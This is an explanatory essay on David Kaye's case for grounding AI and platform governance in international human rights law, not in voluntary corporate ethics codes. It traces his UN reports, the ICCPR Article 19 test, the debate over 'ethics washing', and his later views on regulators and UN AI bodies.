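# David Kaye's argument for human rights law over corporate ethics in AI governance

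## What does David Kaye argue, and what law does he rely on?

David Kaye, an American professor of international law, argues that the basic rules for AI systems and online platforms should come from international human rights law, the treaties and authoritative interpretations that oblige states to respect and protect individual rights. Many companies prefer to write AI ethics codes, which are voluntary statements of values such as fairness or transparency. Kaye does not object to these codes as a supplement to human rights law, but he does not think they can replace it.

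According to his published CV, Kaye was a lawyer at the US State Department from 1995 to 2005, first in the Office of the Legal Adviser in Washington and then at the embassy in The Hague, where he dealt with international courts and tribunals. He has taught law at the University of California, Irvine, since 2012. From August 2014 to July 2020 he was also the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an unpaid independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to report on that subject. A Special Rapporteur can investigate, publish and write to governments (Kaye sent hundreds of letters a year) but cannot order anyone to do anything.

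Kaye makes most of his argument in two UN reports, which apply the same law. The first, *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (April 2018), deals with content moderation, meaning decisions by a platform's people or software to remove, restrict or demote what users post. The second, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (August 2018), deals with AI, and Kaye asked readers to treat it as a companion to the first.

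### The Covenant

Most of that law comes from one treaty, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), known as the ICCPR or the Covenant. It binds the states that have ratified it, 170 of them by Kaye's count in April 2018. A state can attach conditions, called reservations, when it joins. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek points out in *U.N. Special Rapporteur’s Latest Report on Online Content Regulation* (2018) that the United States entered reservations so that international speech rules more restrictive than its own First Amendment would not bind it.

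Kaye uses Article 19 more than any other article, and he interprets it using the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). The Committee is a group of experts who monitor how states apply the Covenant, and is separate from the Council that appointed Kaye. In a general comment, the experts explain how they interpret a given article.

Unlike the right to expression, the right to hold an opinion under Article 19 is absolute. No law or state of emergency can justify interfering with it, and a government may not criminalise an opinion or coerce anyone into holding or dropping one. The Committee has found that coercive offers of preferential treatment can also violate this right. It is much less clear how the right applies to search engines and newsfeeds, where software chooses what people see before they form an opinion. Kaye raises this problem in the August report but concedes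 that there is hardly any case law on it, so many questions remain unanswered for now.

The right to expression covers seeking, receiving and imparting information and ideas of all kinds, in any medium and across borders, including speech that many people find deeply offensive. A state may limit it only if the limit passes the three-part test in Article 19(3).

Suppose a government passes a law ordering platforms to delete "extremist" posts. Under the first part of the test, the limit must rest on clear law. The UN Human Rights Committee takes this to mean that the public must have access to the rule, that its wording must be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it, and that it must not give officials unfettered discretion. A statute that never defines "extremist" would probably fail this part of the test, and a secret order would fail.

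A restriction must also serve one of the only aims the Covenant allows, which are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A government cannot justify a restriction by its wish to avoid embarrassment. Public morals is the vaguest of these aims, but the Committee does not accept restrictions that derive from a single religious or philosophical tradition.

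Finally, the limit must be necessary and proportionate, so it must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its purpose. The state must prove a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. The Committee says that a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, is not necessary if the state could have protected them without restricting speech. But the Committee accepted moving a teacher to a non-teaching job after the teacher published material hostile to a religious community, because the move protected children of that faith in the school district.

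A limit has to pass all three parts of the test. This includes the laws that Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to pass against advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

Articles 17 and 26 also matter to the AI report. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence. Kaye treats privacy as a gateway to free expression, and he worries about systems that infer a person's religion, health or sexual orientation from data that doesn't include it. Article 26 guarantees equality before the law and obliges states to prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, language and political opinion. It applies even if the state has breached no other right. One of Kaye's examples of bias is Instagram's DeepText filter, which identified "Mexican" as a slur because its training data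 associated the word with "illegal".

Article 2(3) gives people whose rights were violated a right to a remedy, meaning a way to have the violation examined, stopped and repaired. Kaye adds that people must know the remedy exists and that the investigation must be prompt, thorough and impartial. The article also obliges states to ensure that the authorities enforce a remedy once it is granted. AI makes it harder to begin seeking a remedy, because people who do not know that software made a decision about them have no reason to complain.

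### What binds states and what companies are asked to do

These articles do not bind companies directly, because companies are not parties to the Covenant. If a platform removes a user's lawful post, the user cannot bring a claim against the platform under the Covenant.

However, states must also protect people from abuses by private parties. The UN Human Rights Committee applies this duty to Article 19, at least to the extent that the rights can apply between private persons. A government breaches the duty when it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress an abuse, so it is not answerable for everything a company does. It also has considerable discretion in choosing those steps. The binding law therefore applies to companies only indirectly, through whatever legislation and enforcement a particular government provides.

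Kaye fills the gap with the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a standard of conduct that the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles apply to every business, whatever its size or sector, even where the local government neglects its own obligations. They are soft law, meaning international standards that guide conduct but cannot be enforced as a treaty. Their opening pages say that nothing in them should be read as creating new obligations in international law, and the commentary distinguishes a company's responsibility to respect rights from its legal liability, which remains largely a matter for national law.

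A made-up case helps explain the principles. In it, a platform plans to let software delete posts in a country where it has never operated.

The company's most senior leadership first approves a public policy commitment to respect human rights. The company then builds that commitment into its ordinary procedures, including the targets and incentives it sets for staff. Before the launch, it begins human rights due diligence, the ongoing work of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm it may do to people's rights. It asks, for example, whose speech the software might wrongly delete and which groups are already at risk. Under the principles, this review covers risks to the people affected as well as the risks to the company that an ordinary corporate review would cover. The company repeats the exercise when the product changes or when social tensions rise.

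As part of this work, the company should talk directly to the people its software may affect, accounting for language and other barriers. Where direct contact is impossible, it should consult independent experts or human rights defenders.

The company then has to mitigate the harms it found, and how it does so depends on its part in them. If its own software causes the harm, the company should stop or prevent it. If the company only contributes, it should end its contribution and use whatever leverage it has over the others involved. If it is linked to the harm only through a business partner's conduct, it should still use its leverage, and if it has none and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship. A company that cannot address every harm at once starts with the most severe. It tracks whether its measures work and reports on them. If local law conflicts with human rights,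 it should honour the principles behind those rights as far as it can.

Finally, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should remedy it or cooperate in remedying it. It should also run or join a complaints process that people know about and trust, with a clear procedure and an approximate timetable. It must not use that process to stop people from going to court.

In the April report, Kaye states that the Guiding Principles are "non-binding". He argues that companies should adopt them anyway because of the companies' "overwhelming role in public life globally". This argument from power and responsibility is reasonable, but it creates no legal duty. In August, he writes more loosely that the principles "require" companies to do all this with their AI systems, and that companies have responsibilities "under human rights law". A reader could easily mistake this wording for a description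 of binding law.

### The April report and "platform law"

Douek describes the April report as the first UN report to examine the regulation of user-generated content. To prepare it, Kaye collected 21 submissions from states and 29 from others, only one of them a company. He also visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit and Twitter. He hoped to visit companies in Beijing, Moscow, Seoul and Tokyo but had not yet done so, so his account of how companies work internally is based largely on Silicon Valley.

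Kaye called the companies' system of speech rules "platform law". Companies wrote the rules for billions of people, enforced them and heard the few appeals they allowed. Most did not explicitly base their rules on any body of law, national or international. Twitter's terms at the time let it close an account "for any or no reason". Its rules prohibited behaviour that "incites fear about a protected group", a phrase that Kaye thought too subjective to apply consistently. Companies often did not tell users why they had removed a post. Governments also avoided the courts by reporting posts as breaches of a company's own terms.

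Kaye's central recommendation is that companies should recognise human rights law as the "authoritative global standard" for freedom of expression on their platforms, ahead of both the varying laws of states and the companies' own private interests. The standard has authority because states negotiated and ratified it, but a court could not enforce it against Twitter on that basis.

Kaye wants companies to apply a version of the three-part test to their own rules, an approach he calls "human rights by default". The test requires laws to be clear, so company rules would have to be specific enough for users to predict what will get a post removed. It also requires restrictions to be necessary, so companies would have to explain each type of action and show when they use something milder than deletion, such as a warning or an age restriction. He also proposes that companies publish a kind of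 case law, with worked examples of their decisions, and set up an independent "social media council", modelled on press councils, to hear complaints from across the industry.

Kaye argues that companies should adopt human rights law because national laws differ too much to serve a platform that wants one set of rules for users everywhere. He also appeals to their self-interest. A company can better defend refusing a censorship demand if it can cite international standards and not just its own rules, provided it follows those standards itself. This is probably his best practical argument, though citing a treaty does not remove the commercial pressure. Pakistan blocked YouTube for three years, and Google eventually set up a local version that was open to government removal demands. Douek observes that a government with a valuable market or a strong state has a lot of leverage over a platform.

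Even in 2018, Kaye wanted some requirements to be binding. He asked governments to restrict content only through an order from an independent court, and to focus regulation on company transparency and remedies. If companies kept failing to provide remedies, he wrote, legislators and judges might have to step in. That August he added that states should pursue schemes requiring businesses to carry out impact assessments and audits of their AI. But he was wary of a single comprehensive AI law, which he thought might not suit such a fast-moving field.

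### The ethics codes of 2018

By the time Kaye turned to AI, much of the policy discussion was about ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, a policy brief published by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Kate Saslow and Philippe Lorenz describe companies, governments and international organisations discussing principles for fair, accountable, responsible or safe AI. Their examples include the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and a select committee of the British House of Lords. Kaye noted with concern that the Lords committee's 2018 report, some 200 pages long, did not mention human rights once.

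Technology companies made similar promises long before the AI codes. In the April report, Kaye quotes Google's 2004 stock-market filing, in which the company wrote of doing "good things for the world" even at some short-term cost, and a 2013 filing in which Twitter promised policies to improve "a free and global conversation". Neither company said in these passages what users could do if it fell short.

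In August Kaye asked those writing ethics codes to ground them in human rights principles, not to stop writing them. He wrote that ethics could not replace rights that already bind every state by law.

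## Why does he think ethics codes cannot replace human rights law?

Kaye spends only a few sentences of the August 2018 report on ethics. He notes that companies and governments are launching more and more ethics initiatives for AI, and writes that their focus on ethics will "often imply resistance to human rights-based regulation". This criticism is milder than people sometimes suggest, since he does not claim that it always does or accuse everyone who drafts a code of bad faith.

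He also thinks an ethics framework can help people work through a particular problem or work out what a right means in a specific situation. For example, Article 19 does not specify how many opposing opinions a newsfeed should show, and an ethics framework might help engineers decide. But he objects to using ethics in place of human rights, "to which every State is bound by law". Not every state has ratified the Covenant, so this phrase is right only if it also covers other human rights treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

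Shorter versions of his view tend to be blunter. A summary on his website, Freedex, reads "Ethics-based frameworks are not enough". The digital rights network EDRi, in *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI’s impact on human rights* (2018), paraphrased him as saying that ethics is not a "cover" for neglecting binding regulation. The word "cover" suggests a deliberate attempt to avoid regulation, but Kaye's own text does not say whether there is one.

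### The charge of ethics washing

Kaye supports his remark about resistance with a single citation, to a five-page essay by the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argues that policymakers who are unable or unwilling to regulate have turned to ethics as the easy option. He calls using ethical language to look responsible while avoiding regulation "ethics washing", a term he takes from a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden. A related habit is "ethics shopping", picking whichever set of principles suits you.

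In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed at a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. But she would not accept responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

His other example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for companies to implement those rights. He calls the result "potential fundamental rights" because nobody could go to court over them. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but never specified what would trigger it. Wagner draws the odd conclusion that companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anyone turned them into law.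 The Commission also planned to draw on principles from its ethics advisers. They had added sustainability and left out freedom of assembly, a right they would have been much less likely to omit by accident if they had started from a treaty.

These examples show that ethics can serve as a way around the law, but not how common this is. Kaye's claim that it "often" does is plausible but thinly supported.

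Wagner doesn't reject ethics either. He lists six minimum conditions for a serious framework, including early involvement of outsiders, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with existing law. He applies them to human rights frameworks too, so a company cannot meet them just by relabeling its ethics framework as a human rights framework.

Kaye's complaint that the Lords committee never mentioned human rights isn't literally true, because the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* lists the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project among its witnesses. That listing is hardly a discussion of human rights, though, and the committee's evidence on ethics codes supports Kaye's argument more than the omission does. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company made sure staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled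 to answer. The entrepreneur Mike Lynch thought voluntary measures could not work because nobody agreed on what was acceptable. The investor Eileen Burbidge disagreed, arguing that companies with ethics boards would attract more customers. The committee recommended an ethics code despite its worry about a "meaningless box-ticking exercise".

Another parliamentary committee has since come closer to Kaye's position. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that Britain needed an AI bill to protect human rights. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government missed the deadline to respond and has made no commitments.

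The legal scholar Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is growing but warns that its critics have begun to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy altogether. Kaye mostly avoids this mistake because he gives ethics a real role.

### Three reasons to start from law

Kaye's writing and remarks from 2018 and 2019 suggest three reasons, which can be called universality, accountability and established legitimacy. He does not set them out as a list in the August report, and he states some much more openly than others.

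Kaye makes the universality argument explicitly in the April 2018 report for the United Nations, though there he applies it to content moderation rather than AI in general. A global platform needs common rules, but national laws differ too much to provide them, and a company's own values vary with its business model and with vague claims about what its "community" wants. Human rights law already offers standards that apply across borders, so he concludes that platforms should base their rules on it.

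Mark Zuckerberg had said he wanted Facebook to find a process for reflecting the values of communities in different places. Kaye replied that human rights law already contained both the process and the standards. In an article on online hatred the following year, Kaye (2019) still urged companies and governments to abandon "standardless policies".

A common standard can still allow different decisions in different places. Kaye suggests that companies talk to indigenous groups from several regions to learn how to judge nudity in its cultural context. He also warns that software built on the assumptions of a company's home country may discriminate against users elsewhere.

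Companies do seem to want common rules. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that tech companies told British parliamentarians they would welcome more harmonised global standards, at a February 2026 hearing with Meta and Microsoft executives on the panel. But they could harmonise around a technical safety standard or a weak ethics code, so their wish only partly supports Kaye's case for human rights law. In the August report he asks companies to design AI around "universal human rights principles" without repeating the argument, which is stronger for a global newsfeed than for software that one hospital uses in one country.

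The accountability argument needs more reconstruction because its parts come from different sources. The August report says that human rights law binds states, and it discusses assessments, audits and remedies at length. The contrast with unenforceable codes comes mainly from Wagner and from Kaye's later speeches. The combined argument is that people can't challenge an AI decision they don't know about, so someone else must have a duty to disclose it, check it and repair any harm. A voluntary code creates no such legal duty, but human rights law does create duties for states.

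Kaye also expects governments to depend more and more on companies, which have the data and the money to build AI. He sees a "very real risk" that states will hand these companies increasingly difficult censorship and surveillance tasks. Ethics codes written by the companies themselves would be a poor check on this. But the argument for human rights law is stronger for governments than for companies, since the Guiding Principles are not binding.

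Writing about online speech, Kaye argues that international standards give a company a more legitimate basis for refusing a censorship demand. A company whose terms of service depend on its own discretion can object that removing a post would hurt its business model, but this is unlikely to persuade a minister. If its rules rest on the Covenant instead, it can ask a state that has ratified the Covenant to honour the limits on censorship that the state has already accepted.

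Kaye makes this argument most bluntly in a New York talk, transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *La police de la parole* (2019), where he tells companies to "junk" their terms of service on content and rewrite them on the basis of human rights law. He expects this to create some "friction" that can slow censorship down, though he does not expect a country like Turkey to apologise and withdraw its demand. The April report includes practical ways to create friction, such as insisting on a written request with a specific legal basis, asking the government to narrow the request, and challenging it in court. A good company lawyer could do much of this without mentioning human rights. Still, this friction is the clearest advantage human rights law has over an ethics code, because governments have ratified human rights treaties but not companies' AI principles.

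### What a company would have to do

Kaye wants companies to tell people when software is making a decision about them, whether a human reviews it, and when their data will feed an AI system. He compares this to the notices near security cameras, and suggests using pop-up boxes. He wants companies to explain publicly, in ordinary language, what the system is for and how it affects people, though they need not include source code. He also wants them to publish figures on how much content their software removes, how often human moderators approve its suggestions, and how often users contest a removal and win.

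Kaye wants companies to carry out a human rights impact assessment, a study of whose rights an AI system might harm, before they develop, buy or use the system. Company staff and outside reviewers would share the work. Companies should publish the results and repeat the assessment when they take an existing system into a new country. They should also consult the public before they finalise the product, while the answers can still change it.

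An assessment made in advance can miss things, so Kaye also asks for continuing audits by independent experts. Companies object that audits would expose their trade secrets. He accepts that this concern may be well founded but lists several ways around it. A company could deposit its algorithm with a trusted third party, which would examine it in confidence. Regulators could inspect it privately, as they already do with gambling machines in Australia and New Zealand. More speculatively, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a program has a certain property without revealing the program. In an interview with Orange, *Safeguarding human rights in the age of AI*, he adds that governments should define how far a company can rely on trade secrecy.

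To prevent discrimination, Kaye asks companies to examine a system's inputs and outputs. They should look for groups missing from the training data, remove discriminatory material, and correct for the historical patterns that remain. He cites facial recognition, where training on mostly white and male faces led to error rates of up to 20% for women and people with darker skin. Because cleaning the data may not be enough, companies should also keep monitoring the system's results.

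Finally, Kaye argues that a human should review complaints. He doubts software can provide an effective remedy for decisions made by software, because it lacks discretion, independence and a grasp of context. He recognizes that companies will object to the cost of appeals, and suggests that they share the work through industry-wide ombudsman schemes.

### DeepText as an illustration

Instagram introduced its DeepText comment filter in June 2017. According to SiliconANGLE's *Instagram sets artificial intelligence loose on toxic speech and spam* (2017), the company said it had trained the system to recognise certain offensive and spammy comments, but did not explain in detail how it worked. Kaye does not say how many comments the filter affected when it treated "Mexican" as a slur, and he does not apply the legal tests to the case himself.

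Suppose, for example, that someone writes "my Mexican grandmother makes this better" under a cooking video, and DeepText hides the comment. Suppose also that Instagram has agreed to apply the three-part test to its own rules, as Kaye recommends.

The rule would probably fail the requirement of clarity. A user who reads that Instagram hides offensive comments could not predict that the word "Mexican" will trigger the filter. The aim is easier to defend, because protecting other users from abuse can count as protecting their rights. But hiding this comment protects nobody, so it cannot be necessary. Instagram also had milder options. Users could already choose words they didn't want to see, and a human could have checked doubtful comments before the software hid them.

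The filter also raises a discrimination issue because it makes it harder for people to mention being Mexican. Article 26 covers discrimination based on national origin, even when it is unintended. Under Kaye's approach, Instagram should have checked the training data for this kind of association and then tested which groups lost the most comments.

To get a remedy, the user first has to learn that software hid the comment. A person at Instagram should then review the complaint and restore the comment. The company should also correct the filter so that it doesn't hide the next comment about someone's Mexican grandmother.

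Suppose Instagram had only promised to be fair. The House of Lords committee proposed something similar for its code. One of the five suggested principles listed in Research Live's *UK needs AI code of ethics, says Lords report* is that AI should operate on "principles of intelligibility and fairness". An engineer could call DeepText fair because it treats every comment containing the word the same way. A Mexican user could call it unfair because most of the harm falls on people like them. The principle gives them no way to settle the disagreement, and it doesn't establish whether Instagram must notify the user, who should hear the complaint, or what the company has to repair.

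This comparison is slightly unfair to ethics codes. A longer code could require notice, audits and human review, and a company that followed it might catch the mistake just as quickly. Human rights law also leaves a lot to judgement, including what counts as necessary. However, a company can delete inconvenient parts of its own code, which it cannot do with the Covenant.

### From caution in 2018 to Helsinki in 2019

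Kaye's early position has a gap. If voluntary codes are inadequate, and the Guiding Principles do not bind companies either, then much of the regulation has to come from national legislation. Yet in August 2018 he was wary of a comprehensive AI law. No state had proposed one at the time, and he feared that legislators would make up for a lack of detail with provisions that were too strict or too loose. He thought rules for particular sectors might be preferable, and that existing law, such as data protection, might sometimes be enough.

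In the interview with Orange, he also said that "some self-regulation is possible" if companies carry out human rights impact assessments. He saw a use for joint statements of principles too, because they could influence how judges decide future lawsuits over AI.

Kaye was firmer at a Council of Europe conference in Helsinki in February 2019. In his speech, which he posted on Freedex, he said that company self-regulation alone "will not be tolerable over the long term". His August 2018 report had said that ethics codes could complement commitments to human rights but not substitute for them. In Helsinki he repeated the sentence but changed "commitments" to "legally binding commitments". He didn't specify which law or treaty should bind companies, but he suggested that states could require disclosure. He also admitted that nobody had yet created a template for courts and other independent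 institutions to identify and remedy violations.

In the same speech, Kaye warned against the wrong kind of regulation. He was particularly concerned about upload filters, software that checks a post and can block it before anyone sees it. He saw pressure for them in European debates about terrorist content and hate speech, and in Article 13 of the draft EU Copyright Directive. He feared that such laws would provide a template for using AI in ways that interfere with fundamental rights.

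In the New York talk that June, he used Germany to explain the problem. Its justice minister, Heiko Maas, had first persuaded platforms to accept a voluntary code on hate speech. After about a year, Maas decided the code was not working and turned to a law, NetzDG, with fines of up to €50 million. Kaye approved of the law's reporting requirements. But he objected that it left companies to decide what German law prohibited, with essentially no public oversight, and that only the richest companies could easily afford to comply. He wanted governments to make companies explain and correct their decisions, and thought the threat of heavy fines would encourage companies to delete too much.

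## How has his argument developed since 2020?

Kaye left his UN post in July 2020. That year he also became independent chair of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary body whose members include technology companies. *David Kaye*, a profile from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives his term as chair as 2020 to 2024.

Kaye had always accepted voluntary commitments as an addition to the law, so chairing a voluntary body with company members was consistent with his criticism of company self-regulation. His account of the law changed after 2020, as he became more specific about what public regulators should do and more worried about who would control them. From late 2023 he also criticised governments for leaving human rights out of their AI policies.

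### Regulators and courts

In December 2020, Kaye and Jason Pielemeier, a colleague at GNI, wrote an article on platform regulation, *The Right Way to Regulate Digital Harms*. It drew on a GNI project in which experts examined scores of content laws and proposals from more than a dozen countries. Kaye and Pielemeier applied the three-part test from Article 19. Tanzania's ban on online content that "promotes annoyance" was far too vague. The European Union was proposing to make companies of every size remove terrorist content within an hour and filter for it in advance. Kaye and Pielemeier thought this disproportionate because it would also catch many acceptable posts and only the dominant companies could easily afford it.

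These points match Kaye's position in 2018. The newer part is the division of responsibility among companies, regulators and independent bodies. Companies would publish as much as possible about how they moderate content, and give the legitimately sensitive details to regulators and independent experts. A regulator with enough money and expertise would use this information to issue guidance and oversee the company's moderation system. Users could appeal to independent bodies when the system made a mistake.

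Courts or other democratically accountable bodies would handle the most sensitive content. Kaye and Pielemeier's example was a French law that gives judges a fast-track procedure for alleged election disinformation. They called the law imperfect but liked that it took these decisions away from companies. They contrasted it with a hate speech law that France's Constitutional Council had struck down, partly because it bypassed the courts.

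In 2018 Kaye suggested that legislators might have to step in if companies kept failing. In the 2020 article, a public regulator supervises the platforms from the start. This gives the state a considerably larger role, though the regulator oversees the system rather than ruling on individual posts. The article leaves open how courts would cope with the volume. A fast hearing might work for a few disputed claims during an election, but a large platform makes too many sensitive decisions for any court to hear.

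The article also helps explain Kaye's work at GNI. He and Pielemeier wrote that companies "can and should" apply rules that advance human rights whatever governments do. They also offered GNI's arrangement for companies to share information about government demands as a model for giving outsiders access to sensitive material. On this view, a voluntary body can do useful work where the law is missing or bad, and can test methods that regulators might later adopt, but a regulator is still needed.

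Kaye also continued to address companies directly. His CV lists an October 2022 essay, "Human rights standards should guide company decisions", written for a conference on whether social media companies should restore Donald Trump's accounts. This approach leaves the decision to the company, so Kaye had not given up advising platforms in favor of public regulation.

He applied the same law to his own government. In March 2023, when Congress was considering restrictions on TikTok, his law clinic at Irvine published a report on the proposals. UCI Law (2023) quoted him urging American officials to "rigorously review any potential restrictions according to human rights law". He feared that they would otherwise encourage a new wave of internet restrictions around the world. His colleague Hinako Sugiyama added that a privacy law covering every social media platform would probably do more about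 the government's stated concerns. If a privacy law would protect Americans' data just as well, a restriction on one platform would fail the necessity requirement because it would not be the least intrusive measure.

### Who enforces the rules

By 2024 the EU had adopted its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and report on the risks they create, and Britain had passed its Online Safety Act. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Techdirt's *Even The Most Well-Meaning Internet Regulations Can Cause Real Harm* quotes at length, Kaye recommended judging such laws by an "Orban test". Lawmakers should ask whether they would be comfortable with Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, or someone like him enforcing the law.

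His main evidence was the conduct of Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act. Three days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Breton wrote to Elon Musk about illegal content and disinformation on X and asked for an answer within 24 hours. He also sent letters to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Kaye pointed out that the act lets the Commission take action only after a careful technical review. During riots in France that July, Breton had also threatened to ban platforms from EU territory, which Kaye said was beyond the commissioner's authority. A less scrupulous commissioner could follow Breton's example.

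Kaye worried that the British act could break the encryption that dissidents and everyone else rely on. The act gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, power to make companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Ofcom seemed to be avoiding such orders, but it could still issue them. In the United States, he criticised the proposed Kids Online Safety Act partly because elected state attorneys general would enforce some of it. He thought an independent regulator like Ofcom would reduce the danger of partisan enforcement.

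This adds a condition to the 2020 article. Moving power from companies to a public body is not enough, because the public body may be worse. Kaye already knew this risk from his six years documenting government censorship at the UN, but he now raised it about laws whose general purpose he supported.

He sounded much warmer about Europe's Digital Services Act in September 2025, when he testified at a House Judiciary Committee hearing called "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". In *Written Testimony of David Kaye*, Kaye (2025) rejected the charge that the law is censorship. He argued that it created no new rules about what people may say. It required platforms to notify users of moderation decisions, let them appeal, be open about their systems, and assess and reduce risks. In 2018, Kaye had asked companies to do most of this voluntarily.

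He presented the act as an answer to "unaccountable platform power" and asked why "a handful of billionaires from the Bay Area" should have so much control over speech. He still had concerns about the British act, especially its age checks, but noted that people could challenge it in court.

Kaye does not mention Breton in his testimony, surely in part because he was answering politicians who called the whole European approach censorship, and he spent much of his time on the Trump administration's own attacks on speech. His earlier warning is compatible with the testimony, because officials can abuse a well-designed law. But he conceded to Congress that some of the risks platforms must assess, such as interference with elections and public debate, are "difficult-to-define". A political commissioner could most easily exploit those risks, and the testimony would have been stronger if Kaye had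 repeated his warning.

### Governments that leave out human rights

In 2018, Kaye's main target was companies and others who preferred ethics to law. By 2023, governments were active on AI, and he turned his attention to them. In *The race to lead on AI risks sidelining human rights*, Kaye (2023) described a "dizzying" competition between governments to lead on AI and warned that it risked leaving the main dangers AI poses to human rights unaddressed.

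His examples varied widely. The United States had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then an executive order. China required AI systems to "uphold the core socialist values". The EU was still arguing over its AI Act, and Britain had hosted a summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration on "frontier AI risk". Kaye was more hopeful about the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which was drafting an AI treaty that promised to put human rights at the centre.

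He sharpened this comparison in February 2024, writing that of the leading initiatives only the Council of Europe's draft was "expressly founded on norms of international law". The word "international" matters because the EU's AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, but takes them from the EU's own Charter. The Act therefore gives people in Europe some protection but does little for a person in Kenya affected by a system built in California. Kaye was largely concerned with people outside the jurisdictions writing the rules.

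### The UN's AI advisory body

In February 2024, Kaye reviewed the UN's own work in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye, 2024). Secretary-General António Guterres had announced the Advisory Body in October 2023, with 39 members from industry, government, universities and civil society, and it published its thirty-page interim report that December. Kaye found much to like in the report. The Body argued that a small number of companies and states held most of the power over AI, while the harms fell unevenly. It also observed that AI governance in many countries can amount to "self-policing" by the developers and users of the systems. Kaye read this as a call for regulation in the public interest, although the Body had seemed to welcome industry's own initiatives a few pages earlier.

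His central objection was that the Body put international law in the last of its five guiding principles, alongside the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets. Kaye wrote that international law "could have been the first principle, providing a foundation for everything else".

The numbering matters because some of the Body's aims conflict. Under its third principle, the Body favours both protecting personal data and making data more available for AI. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether a company may train a system on patients' records. The principle supports either answer. Kaye asked whether human rights concerns such as privacy or the drive for innovation should decide such a case. If the ministry starts from Article 17 of the Covenant, it at least has to show that its interference with privacy is neither unlawful nor arbitrary, though that won't settle every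 case.

Kaye was also surprised that the Body never mentioned the UN's Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights. The office and the Human Rights Council's independent experts had already done significant work on AI, including, as he noted, his own 2018 report. He wanted the office to have a central role, but he also described it as one of the UN's most poorly resourced institutions, which is a serious difficulty for his proposal.

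The Body had not cited the UN Guiding Principles either. Kaye wanted the Body to use them to explain that states have "obligations" to address harm by private actors, while businesses have "responsibilities" to prevent and mitigate it. This wording is more careful than his in August 2018. But in the 2024 article he also mentions "rules already binding on states and private actors", so he still sometimes made the principles sound like law.

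He then asked the Body to work through some of the harms it had named, such as discrimination, disinformation and surveillance, and show which rule of international law applies and which institution could respond. He suggested starting with AI-made disinformation about elections, since so many countries were voting in 2024. The available institutions included the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties, and the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's records. These can press governments to act but can't give orders to AI companies, so even Kaye's suggested example would reach companies through states.

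Kaye found it "puzzling" that, if concentrated power was the problem, the Body had not considered competition law. Human rights law mostly concerns what powerful actors do to people, while competition law can limit how powerful a company becomes. By recommending it, Kaye in effect accepted that other kinds of law must supplement human rights law.

He was also sceptical of the Body's enthusiasm for "interoperable" regulation, meaning national rules that fit together. He questioned why one country's AI rules should have to fit another's if the two countries take different approaches to data protection. He could see the benefit for multinational companies, but thought that roughly 190 jurisdictions might reasonably want different rules.

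This seems to conflict with his 2018 case for a common standard. The two are compatible if human rights law is a minimum that applies everywhere and each country may regulate as it likes above it. Kaye probably means something like this, but he doesn't say so explicitly, and a company operating in 190 countries would want to know what the minimum covers.

Finally, he wanted civil society organisations, academics, technical experts and human rights defenders to have "a seat at the governance table". States would still make the final decisions, but these participants would be accredited and could chair the bodies that write or enforce the rules. Otherwise, he thought, governments would dominate the process and large companies would keep their special access to it.

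In the article, Kaye identifies gaps better than he fills them. The Body had set out seven possible functions for a global institution, from scientific assessment to binding rules with enforcement. Kaye described them without choosing between them, so it is unclear how much new binding international law on AI he wants.

### Since February 2024

Kaye's UCI Law faculty page, which runs to July 2026, lists no publication or talk by him after that review with AI in its title. But its news section, which mixes his own articles with press coverage, includes a Tech Policy Press piece called "Where AI Meets Racism at the Border", apparently from late 2025. He has mostly worked on other subjects, including spyware, climate disinformation and what he calls a global crisis of free expression. Readers therefore largely have to infer what he would say about the newest AI systems.

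The treaty he singled out, the Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It gives Kaye's approach a firmer legal basis than any ethics code could. But like the Covenant, it is an agreement between states, so it will affect companies mainly through national law.

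The UN has also given human rights a visible place in its AI discussions. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, included a session on respecting, protecting and promoting human rights. ICNL's *Human Rights and AI Governance* (2026) contains remarks that Zach Lampell, a lawyer at a non-governmental organisation, made there, though speaking at a session is a smaller role than chairing a body that writes the rules.

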